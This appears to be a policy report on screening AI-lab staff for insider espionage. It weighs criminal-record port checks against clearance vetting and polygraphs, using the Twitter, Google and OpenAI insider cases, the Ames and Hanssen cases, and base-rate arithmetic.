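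The government had already turned away many applicants with serious convictions, so few such people had the chance to spy. We therefore can't tell from the data whether someone with a fraud conviction is more likely to sell secrets than someone without one. But many people with acceptable records went on to spy, so a criminal check misses many spies.

A broader count by the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, includes immigrants and commercial espionage. It covers 1,485 people identified as spying on US soil from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States, according to its summary. But it defines spying so widely that it includes 172 people born in Mexico, many of whom had broken arms export law, mainly by selling weapons to drug cartels and other criminal groups. The count is therefore a poor guide to the kind of employee who might steal from a technology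 company.

### Choosing people who will pass

An intelligence service can select people who will pass a screening check, a problem employers don't face when they screen for thieves. TSA's standards are public, so a service can read them and avoid anyone who would fail.

This would hinder the service very little. If it is interested in ten researchers at a lab, and a check refuses 2 percent of people, as TSA's criminal check initially did, there is roughly an 80 percent chance that all ten will pass. If one fails, the service can still approach the other nine. The chance that all ten pass is probably higher in practice, because AI researchers are likely to have fewer convictions than truckers and dockworkers.

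A foreign intelligence service has the most choice over who its insider will be when it places a new applicant, since it can look for someone with a clean record and help them prepare. Cuba gave Velazquez and Montes practice polygraph tests before they began their government careers. When a service recruits an existing employee, it can choose only among people with the right access, but all of them have already passed the employer's check. It does not choose who volunteers, although it can turn down an offer that looks too risky.

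A recent prosecution suggests how a service might pick its targets. The Justice Department (2025) charged two Chinese citizens, Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, with acting as agents of China's Ministry of State Security. According to the complaint, Chen went to a Navy recruitment center in California and photographed a notice board with the names, programs and hometowns of recent recruits. Most listed "China" as their hometown. Chen appears to have sent the photographs to an intelligence officer. The ministry also allegedly told Chen what to say to potential recruits about payment and which Navy jobs it preferred them to take.

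If the allegations are true, the service was looking for people with access and a connection to China. It may not have needed to consider criminal records, because the Navy screens its own recruits. None of these cases proves that a service picked someone for a clean record, but most educated professionals have no convictions anyway.

Terrorist groups have also benefited from people without records, so this weakness is older than the worry about AI labs. Hassan Abujihaad joined the US Navy in 1995 as Paul Hall, aged 19. He later converted to Islam, and around 2000 he began emailing a jihadist website in London from his ship. He had a Secret clearance. A raid in London uncovered a plan of his battle group's movements, and in 2008 a court convicted him of disclosing classified information. He had left the Navy in 2002 with an honorable discharge. He would probably have passed a check like the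 port card's at that point, unless investigators had already connected him to the website and put him on the watchlist.

The problem is probably worse with espionage. The terrorist watchlist at least includes people linked to the threat, whereas TSA has no known equivalent for suspected spies. A spy can also remain useful for decades, as Montes and Myers did, so an intelligence service has good reason to take its time choosing one.

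### What Congress heard in July 2026

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on how threats to the United States had changed since the September 11 attacks. The hearing was part of a yearlong review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

Several witnesses said AI companies had become targets. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the committee that if you worked for China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies," meaning the developers of the most advanced AI. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) also reports that H.R. McMaster, national security advisor in Trump's first term, said counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to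 embed spies and other researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that the targets now include private companies.

These warnings came from people with relevant experience, but the public accounts of the hearing contain little evidence about insiders at AI labs. Defense One's report describes no such cases. Its background examples are distillation, which needs no insider, and the theft of data on military aircraft. Jones's written testimony cites the recent conviction of John Rogers for working with Chinese intelligence, but Rogers had been an adviser at the Federal Reserve.

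There may well be cases that the witnesses could not discuss in public. A company that discovers a spy has little reason to announce it, and the FBI may want to keep watching a suspect. China also has other ways to get the technology. At a separate hearing in June, lawmakers listed cyber operations and commercial investments alongside economic espionage, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026). The testimony therefore supports the view that foreign services want what the labs have, but it doesn't show how often they use employees to get it.

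The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, called for stronger partnerships between government and private companies, but said the United States must not copy the surveillance systems of authoritarian states. Defense One notes that the White House has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it has for quantum technology.

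## Would these checks have stopped the known cases at technology companies?

Most of the spies in PERSEREC's data stole from the government. Three cases at California technology companies are closer to what an AI lab faces. Saudi officials got private data about Twitter users through two of the company's employees. An engineer at Google copied its designs for AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China. The third case, which concerns a hidden recorder at OpenAI, is still before the courts.

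None of the four employees needed a port card, so TSA never assessed them. Court papers and press reports give some idea of what its check would have found on the day each employee was hired, but they rarely mention that someone has no criminal record, so these estimates involve some guesswork.

### Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter in November 2013. He managed its media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, helping broadcasters, brands and well-known people use the service. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, had started about three months earlier as an engineer who kept the site running. He had come to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship and earned degrees in computer science. *Criminal Complaint* (2019), by the FBI agent Letitia Wu, describes how Saudi officials approached each of them.

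Abouammo's Saudi contacts began as ordinary business. In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a news personality's account, and Twitter gave him the task. A month later a business council asked him to arrange an office tour for some Saudi entrepreneurs. The visitors on June 13 included an official who ran a charity for a member of the royal family and later headed that person's private office. The two men met again in London that December, and the official gave Abouammo a luxury watch. Abouammo later advertised it for sale online and refused to take less than $25,000.

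Within a week of the London meeting, Abouammo began looking up private information about Twitter users. On seven days between December and February, he opened the contact details of a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family who had more than a million followers. He also looked up a second critic, who was impersonating a member of the family. In February 2015 the official wired $100,000 to a relative of Abouammo's in Beirut, who had opened a bank account there ten days earlier. The official sent another $100,000 in July and the same amount in January 2016. By then Abouammo had left Twitter for a job in Seattle, but he was still passing the official's requests to his former colleagues.

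Alzabarah's contact was Ahmed Almutairi, who controlled a Saudi marketing company that worked for the royal family. They spoke by phone in February 2015 and had dinner a few days later. Almutairi posted a photograph of the two of them and remarked that Alzabarah was the only Saudi at Twitter. In May, at the request of the royal's private office, Alzabarah flew across the country to the Washington area and stayed for less than 12 hours.

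A week later he started accessing user accounts. By mid-November he had looked at the data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,500 of them on a single day in June. Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests for information about at least 33 of the users he looked at. On June 6 he looked up four accounts, and that evening the official saved a note about the same four people that included details such as one user's last login. Wu adds that Alzabarah's job gave him no reason to look at individual accounts.

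The complaint describes no payment to Alzabarah. In notes the FBI found in his Apple account, he wondered whether he might qualify for a reward the Saudi government had announced, complained that others had taken credit for his work, and wrote that he wanted a permanent position. He also mentioned a problem of his father's that he had expected the Saudis to help with. He seems to have hoped for favors, and nothing in the notes suggests that anyone threatened him.

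Twitter confronted Alzabarah on December 2, 2015. He admitted opening the accounts but claimed he had only been curious. The company suspended him, took his laptop and escorted him out of the building. The next morning he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter, and he resigned by email on the way. Wu does not explain what first alerted Twitter, but FBI agents were watching Alzabarah on the evening of the confrontation, so the government probably already suspected him.

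Prosecutors charged all three men in November 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* reported that Alzabarah and Almutairi were believed to be in Saudi Arabia, so the claims about their conduct remain allegations. Abouammo stood trial in San Francisco, where a jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, conspiracy to commit fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record, but acquitted him on several other fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

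An appeals court upheld Abouammo's convictions in 2024. In December 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether prosecutors could try the falsified-record charge in San Francisco. Abouammo made the record, an invoice for consulting work, at home in Seattle while FBI agents waited in another room. The venue question does not affect his conviction as a foreign agent.

A port check in 2013 would have found almost nothing on Abouammo. As a citizen he would have passed the immigration test automatically, and the complaint mentions no earlier convictions. He first met the Saudi official seven months after Twitter hired him.

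Alzabarah's result is slightly less certain because Wu does not specify which type of work visa Twitter sponsored or what his status was on the day he started. An H-1B visa would have qualified him for a port card. If he was still working under a student visa, TSA might have refused him, but only because of his visa type. His scholarship connected him to the Saudi state before Twitter hired him, but applicants for the port card do not have to say who paid for their education, and a great many Saudi students had such scholarships.

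His later visa history shows the risk of relying on immigration records. After returning home, Alzabarah applied several times for visas to visit the United States, listing the royal family as an employer and the same official as his point of contact. He had a valid visitor visa in May 2019, six months before prosecutors announced the charges. The government may have left it in place in the hope of arresting him when he landed. Either way, checking only whether his visa was valid would not have revealed his work for the official.

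### Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in May 2019. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* describes his job as helping to develop the company's supercomputing data centers. Prosecutors cited in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) said his thefts began about three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him.

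Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a specialized network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The documents would help a rival build the machines that produce model weights, though they are not model weights themselves.

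Prosecutors alleged in their 2024 indictment that Ding copied the text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection at the time. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of the Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China, and he assured potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

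Google noticed further uploads that same month and questioned him, according to the indictment. It later learned that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as his company's chief executive. Staff then searched his earlier network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI arrested him in Newark, California, in March 2024, initially on four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*).

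At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes her telling the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

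The espionage convictions were later set aside. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and the prosecution's evidence on this was mostly about Ding's ambitions. He cited China's national AI policies in presentations to investors. In late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, a scheme to attract skilled people to China, and wrote that he would help the country reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

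In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria denied Ding's motion for an acquittal or a new trial but put off ruling on intent, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

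The trial established that Ding stole the documents and wanted to use them in a Chinese business, probably with state support if he could get it, but not that he intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit. The Justice Department's account of the evidence, written before the acquittal, does not mention an intelligence officer who recruited him or an official who asked him for documents. He looks more like an entrepreneur who stole documents to start a business than a recruited insider, though a lab would lose the same files in either case.

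On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Prosecutors could challenge the acquittal, but *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (The Next Web) describes the legal standard as demanding. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require the proof that a criminal court does, so they add little evidence of a link to the Chinese state.

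Ding would probably have received a port card in May 2019. The accounts of his case mention no earlier convictions, and a sentence this short would be surprising for someone with a serious record. The accounts don't give his immigration status when Google hired him, but he presumably had permission to work, and his Chinese nationality would not have barred him. No one has shown that the Chinese company had approached him by then.

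### OpenAI

No court has tested the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan at trial. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, was an engineer at Meta and then worked for a start-up, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). OpenAI hired him in July 2025.

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the recorder had been there for about two days. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several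 dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join the meetings there.

Another image, from October 5, shows a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and dismissed him, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. The FBI arrested him on October 9. Investigators also allege that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated recorder and encrypt what it stores.

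Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. They did not charge him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. They can prove illegal interception without showing whom the recordings were for. Senior officials still presented the arrest as a national security matter. Kash Patel, the FBI director, said that protecting such technology was one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

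The alleged Saudi connection emerged mainly from the argument over bail. Prosecutors claimed that Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said that he, his wife and their son had one-way tickets to Riyadh via Istanbul for October 12. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that his wife and son left without him after the arrest, on business-class tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought.

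The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay Alfozan's bond, whatever the amount. At the hearing on October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether it would still pay if the bond were $10 million and compared the offer to a blank check, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk.

In November the defense again asked for his release, arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the investigation was not over. They had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). They also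 alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

Tse granted release on November 24 on a $1 million bond and told the court, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Alfozan must pay half of the bond, and three longtime friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

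A bail hearing mostly concerns whether a defendant will return to court, so that remark should not be read as an acquittal. If the recordings are what prosecutors describe, they are strong evidence that someone bugged OpenAI's meetings, but they don't show who, if anyone, they were made for. The tickets and the consulate's offer suggest that Saudi officials took an unusual interest in the defendant, but there could be an innocent explanation, such as the military official being a friend or relative. At the end of November, the charge was still interception.

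Alfozan, too, would probably have passed a port check when OpenAI hired him. Prosecutors arguing to keep him in jail had good reason to mention any earlier convictions, but press accounts of their arguments include none. His exact immigration status is unknown, but he had already worked for two other technology companies. If he knew the member of the royal family before July 2025, that tie existed when he applied, but he would not have had to disclose it on the port card application.

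### The likely results

The table applies the port check to each person as of the day the company hired them. "None reported" means the accounts of the case mention no conviction, which is weaker evidence than a search that found nothing.

| | Criminal record | Terrorist watchlist | Immigration status | Likely result | How the conduct came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, Twitter, November 2013 | None reported | Unknown; no reported match | US citizen | Pass | Unknown; the FBI questioned him in 2018 |
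| Alzabarah, Twitter, August 2013 | None reported | Unknown; no reported match | Saudi citizen; Twitter sponsored a work visa, type and status at hiring unknown | Probably pass | Twitter confronted him over his access to user data; what alerted it is unknown |
| Ding, Google, May 2019 | None reported | Unknown; no reported match | Chinese national; status at hiring unknown | Probably pass | Google noticed uploads, then learned of his company in China |
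| Alfozan, OpenAI, July 2025 (allegations) | None reported | Unknown; no reported match | Saudi citizen; status at hiring unknown | Probably pass | Staff found a recorder, and cameras had filmed him near the room |

The watchlist column is the hardest to fill because the government does not publish the names on the list. But nobody has accused any of the four of terrorism, and the three foreign citizens would probably have had trouble getting visas if they had been on the list, since the government also checks visa applicants against terrorism records.

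The check's broader power to refuse a suspected security threat probably would not have changed these results. TSA would have needed a warning from another agency, and in the Twitter and Google cases there was nothing yet to warn it about. Whether that power would have changed the result for Alfozan depends on what American intelligence knew in July 2025, which is not public.

### If they applied today

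The offense list would not disqualify Ding even now that his case is public, because his remaining convictions are for theft of trade secrets, which is not on the list. The economic espionage counts might have qualified as espionage, but the judge threw them out. TSA can also refuse someone who has spent more than 365 consecutive days in prison, but Ding's sentence is 364 days.

The automatic part of the check would let through a man convicted of stealing AI secrets. TSA could still refuse him under its broader power, and probably would in a case this well known, but someone at the agency would have to make that judgment.

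The interception charge against Alfozan is not on the list either, so even a conviction would not disqualify him automatically. Alzabarah is wanted for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, a crime the list does not name. Abouammo is the only one of the four whom the list would clearly bar, and he would be barred only temporarily, because of his conviction for a fraud conspiracy.

An AI lab could fix some of this by writing its own list of disqualifying crimes that includes trade secret theft, illegal interception and acting as a foreign agent. That would stop a known offender from moving to another lab. It would not have helped Twitter, Google or OpenAI, because none of the four men is known to have had such a conviction when the company hired him.

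### How much three cases can prove

Four people are a small sample. If a third of all insiders at technology companies had a record that the port check would reject, there would still be about a 20 percent chance that four insiders picked at random would all pass (two-thirds to the fourth power). These four are also not fully independent, because the same Saudi official was behind both approaches at Twitter. The cases are consistent with insiders usually passing, but they alone can't rule out that a fair number would fail.

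Large companies commonly check for criminal records before they hire, so earlier screening affects this sample as it does PERSEREC's. The cases are therefore better evidence that a port check would add little to a technology company's existing checks than that convictions don't matter.

All four also attracted attention. Alzabarah accessed thousands of accounts that his job did not require him to, and Ding put stolen files in an account with the company he was stealing from. A patient insider who copied only documents he needed for his work would be much harder to notice, but there is no particular reason to think he would be more likely to have a criminal record.

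The evidence of state involvement varies widely. A jury found that Abouammo acted as an agent of Saudi Arabia, but the man who paid him worked for a member of the royal family, and the jury did not have to decide whether that man belonged to an intelligence service. The claim that Ding was linked to the Chinese government failed in court, and prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with having a link to the Saudi government. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how often foreign intelligence services place or recruit people at AI labs.

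The doubt about state involvement matters more for judging a check that looks for foreign ties than for judging the port check, which would have searched the same records no matter whom the employees were working for. Abouammo met the Saudi official seven months after Twitter hired him, Almutairi's first known call to Alzabarah came a year and a half after Alzabarah was hired, and Ding had been at Google for about three years when the Chinese company courted him. There is no date for the start of Alfozan's alleged contact with the royal family. If it began before July 2025, a check that asked about foreign contacts might have found it, provided that he answered truthfully or someone else knew.

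## Would a stricter check at hiring find the spies?

The port check doesn't cover foreign contacts, so the obvious remedy is a check that does. The government already runs one on people who need a security clearance. An AI lab, perhaps with an agency's help, could screen its researchers in a similar way before giving them access to model weights.

### What an adjudicator weighs

The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), often called SEAD 4, set the standards for clearances. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, and every agency that decides on clearances must use them. They cover thirteen areas: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities, and the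 use of information technology. Criminal conduct is only one of the thirteen, and a credible allegation can count even if nobody ever brought a charge.

Four areas bear most directly on espionage:

- Foreign influence covers relatives, friends, business partners and property abroad, if they divide a person's loyalty or give someone a way to tempt or pressure them. The country matters, especially if it has a record of seeking secrets from Americans. Rare and casual contact eases the concern, as do deep ties to the United States.
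- Foreign preference covers acts that favor another country, such as taking a post in its government or hiding its passport. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone.
- Finances include unpaid debts, gambling and overspending, but also wealth that a person's known income cannot explain. Debts from a divorce or a lost job count for less if the person dealt with them responsibly.
- Outside activities include paid or unpaid work for a foreign government, company or citizen. Giving up the work when told of the conflict can resolve the concern.

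These questions are much more relevant to a lab's problem than the port card's questions. Asking them in 2013 would probably have revealed that Ali Alzabarah, one of the Twitter employees later accused, had studied on a Saudi scholarship. Twitter would then have had to decide how to interpret that.

Under SEAD 4, adjudicators weigh all the reliable information they have about a person, good and bad, without a scoring formula. SEAD 4 calls this the whole-person concept. They consider how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, what the motive was, whether the conduct leaves the person open to pressure, and whether it is likely to happen again. One serious problem or a pattern of smaller ones can be enough for a refusal. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favor of national security. Adjudicators also have options short of refusal, such as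 approving someone on condition that the person accepts extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements.

By the guidelines' own account, the process depends heavily on what applicants disclose. Applicants can be refused for lying on the forms, but only if someone discovers the lie. Resolving doubts against the applicant means accepting some mistaken refusals to miss fewer threats. The number of mistaken refusals depends largely on how rare spies are.

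### The arithmetic of rare spies

Suppose five of a lab's 5,000 staff work for a foreign intelligence service. The base rate, meaning the share of staff who are spies, is one in 1,000. A check flags 80 percent of the spies and 5 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented for illustration.

The check flags four of the five spies and about 250 of the 4,995 innocent people. Only about 1.6 percent of the people it flags are spies.

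If the check wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent people, it produces about 50 false positives, and the share of spies among those flagged rises to about 7 percent. For half of those flagged to be spies, the check could wrongly flag no more than about 0.08 percent of innocent people.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of spies the check detects, and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, then:

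share of flagged people who are spies = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, innocent people outnumber spies so heavily that even with a small *f*, most flags are false alarms. Nobody knows the true base rate at any AI lab. If 50 of the 5,000 staff were spies, the first version of the check would do better, but only about 14 percent of the people it flagged would be spies.

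The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to the use of polygraphs to screen staff at the Energy Department's laboratories. The council was part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The department had been ordered to tighten security after evidence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The council's committee imagined 10 spies among 10,000 employees, the same base rate as in the invented lab.

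| | Spies flagged | Spies who pass | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented check, 5% false positives (5 spies in 5,000) | 4 | 1 | About 250 | 1.6% |
| Invented check, 1% false positives (5 spies in 5,000) | 4 | 1 | About 50 | 7% |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting (10 spies in 10,000) | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict setting (10 spies in 10,000) | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

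The invented check cuts false alarms without missing more spies, but a real test usually can't do both. If an examiner requires stronger signs of lying before failing someone, more innocent people will pass, and so will more spies. At this strict setting, the polygraph gives the right answer for over 99.5 percent of employees but still passes eight of the ten spies. That accuracy means little, because a test that passed everyone would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

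Even these results depend on a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supports. The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the median in its laboratory data was 0.86. Almost all of that research concerned specific incidents, such as mock crimes, and the committee thought accuracy in general screening was almost certainly lower. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

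A background investigation might do better than a polygraph, but it is hard to tell, because an agency that approves a spy usually learns of its mistake only if someone catches the spy. The committee counted background investigations among the alternatives to the polygraph and found that no alternative had been shown to outperform it. An 80 percent detection rate with 5 percent false positives is therefore probably generous.

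The example also assumes that all five spies were already working for the foreign service when the lab checked them. If only one was, and the service recruited the other four later, a check at hiring would have an 80% chance of catching that one spy and would still flag about 250 people.

### Aldrich Ames

The CIA checked Aldrich Ames much more thoroughly than TSA checks a dockworker. He joined the agency full time in 1962, aged 20, as a clerk. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) recounts that he passed a polygraph that March, admitting that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle. A background investigation, finished in May, found nothing negative in police or credit records. He began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985, 23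 years after these checks.

A stricter investigation in 1962 would hardly have helped, because Ames did not yet face the pressures he later described: a divorce settlement, debts he put at no more than about $13,000, and worry about supporting a family with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat he had met in Mexico City in 1982. The CIA reinvestigated him in February 1983 and noted that he could become a bit enthusiastic when he drank too much. It found no serious alcohol problem, although his drinking in Mexico City worried his superiors, and one recommended an assessment.

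Ames took another polygraph in May 1986, a year after he had started spying. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames said he was about to move to Rome and was worried that the Soviets might approach him there. The examiner accepted this and passed him. When the FBI reviewed the charts in 1993, it thought this reaction had never been resolved, and it also saw signs of deception about disclosing classified material.

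By 1989 a check on Ames could have found much more. He earned less than $70,000 a year but had paid cash for a $540,000 house. That November, a colleague who knew that Ames's wife's family was not wealthy reported him. An investigator found three large cash transactions, then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. The CIA did not open a new background investigation until December 1990.

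That investigation, completed on April 12, 1991, was thorough. Colleagues described Ames's spending, his frequent contact with Soviet and East European sources in Rome, and his habit of leaving his safe open. One said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back. The security officer who assessed the results saw no counterintelligence implications.

Ames took his next polygraph that day. The CIA Inspector General found that the examiners never received the results of the background investigation. This time Ames showed signs of deception about contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped the test, and four days later Ames passed with a different examiner. The first examiner noted that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation."

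Ames explained his money by saying that his wife's family was rich, and a CIA officer's brief inquiries in Bogotá seemed to support him. Investigators put the case aside in the fall of 1991. They returned to it the next year, obtained his bank records and matched his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

Investigators had some reason to take his story seriously. In 1988 the same investigator, the only one assigned to the lost operations, had begun looking into another CIA officer who had known about some of them, struggled with polygraphs and spent far more than a government salary. That officer was innocent, and the money really had come from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year, which left the investigator less time to find the actual spy.

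### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen applied to the FBI with a business degree, an accountant's license and four years in the Chicago police. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2003), his background investigation and interviews gave no sign that he was likely to become a spy. He joined in January 1976 and offered his services to Soviet military intelligence in November 1979. He spied on and off until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. He exposed dozens of American sources, at least three of whom were executed.

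There may have been more to find at hiring in Hanssen's case than in Ames's. The inspector general thought Hanssen's personality when he joined the FBI probably mattered more to his first decision to spy than anything that happened to him there. He had low self-esteem and had been fascinated by espionage since he was young. He loved James Bond films, collected spy-related items, and opened a Swiss bank account.

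A more searching interview might have revealed some of this. But many FBI applicants presumably like spy films, and few of them betray the country, so rejecting them all would have produced many false positives for every spy like Hanssen.

His later life would not have worried many adjudicators either. He had six children, went to Mass every day, and had no drinking, drug or gambling problem. The signs were mostly in his finances, which the FBI hardly checked, and in his handling of secrets, where it rarely recorded problems. The FBI never gave him a polygraph or asked him for a financial disclosure form. He put thousands of dollars in KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

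The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen only once, in 1996. The main investigators could not see his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They mostly interviewed references he had supplied and did not interview him. The investigation still found several warning signs, but nobody resolved them.

Hanssen never took a polygraph, partly because the FBI worried about false positives. After Ames's arrest, managers in the bureau's National Security Division argued for random tests, but its leaders refused, largely because they feared implicating innocent employees. The fear was reasonable, given the arithmetic. The search for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen also showed the harm a mistaken suspicion can do. The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report on him, asking whether he could be prosecuted, before it cleared him.

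We can't judge how often checks fail from Ames and Hanssen, who are famous because the checks failed so badly. But of the 209 American spies in PERSEREC's count, about two-thirds held clearances when they began spying, so checks failed in other cases too.

### People the checks may have stopped

All these figures leave out anyone the checks stopped. An applicant who failed the investigation never received secrets to sell, and someone who feared it may never have applied. Even if clearance checks stopped nine out of ten would-be spies, a list of known spies would still be full of people who had passed.

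Some evidence for deterrence comes from the spies themselves. Hanssen told investigators that he "would never have done it" if he had expected a high risk of getting caught. He thought proper financial disclosure would have deterred him most. Ames said he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. Both men said this after they were caught, and it may have suited them to blame lax security.

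Hanssen's behavior is slightly better evidence. He broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991, around the time the FBI and CIA began a new search for spies, which he knew about. He claimed that guilt had made him stop, but the inspector general was skeptical. The Soviet Union was also collapsing that month, which increased the risk that someone there would expose him. It is therefore hard to say how much the search mattered.

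These examples concern employees who feared a later check, and there is less evidence about applicants. Based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, the National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some value in discouraging poor security risks from applying, deterring violations and drawing out admissions. The benefit depends on people believing the test works, whether or not it is accurate.

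That belief can also backfire. Ames said that passing the 1986 polygraph gave him confidence and reduced his anxiety. The council's committee warned that employers could become overconfident in the test and relax other precautions.

None of these investigations measured how many people the checks deterred. A proper study would have to compare similar employees with similar access, some screened and some not, and the groups would have to be enormous because spies are so rare. Deterrence seems likely to work better on a volunteer acting alone than on a foreign intelligence service, which can coach its candidate and send another if the first fails.

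The case of Edward Lee Howard supports checking people before they get access to secrets. The CIA hired him in 1981 and told him about its Moscow operations as part of his training. It fired him in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph. Howard grew bitter and is believed to have given the KGB details of several of those operations. If the CIA had obtained the same admissions before telling him about the operations, he would have had little to betray. The case also shows that dismissing a flagged employee can be risky.

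### Using a flag to start an inquiry

A lab does not have to refuse everyone it flags. The council's committee recommended that agencies, if they used polygraph screening at all, treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation. SEAD 4 likewise forbids action against someone based solely on an examiner's reading of a polygraph.

In the invented lab, this would mean 254 inquiries. If each took a week, one investigator would need about five years, so a small team could finish within a year or two. Suppose the inquiries confirmed three of the four flagged spies and wrongly implicated 2 percent of the innocent people. The remaining suspects would be three spies and five innocent people, a much higher proportion of spies than four in 254.

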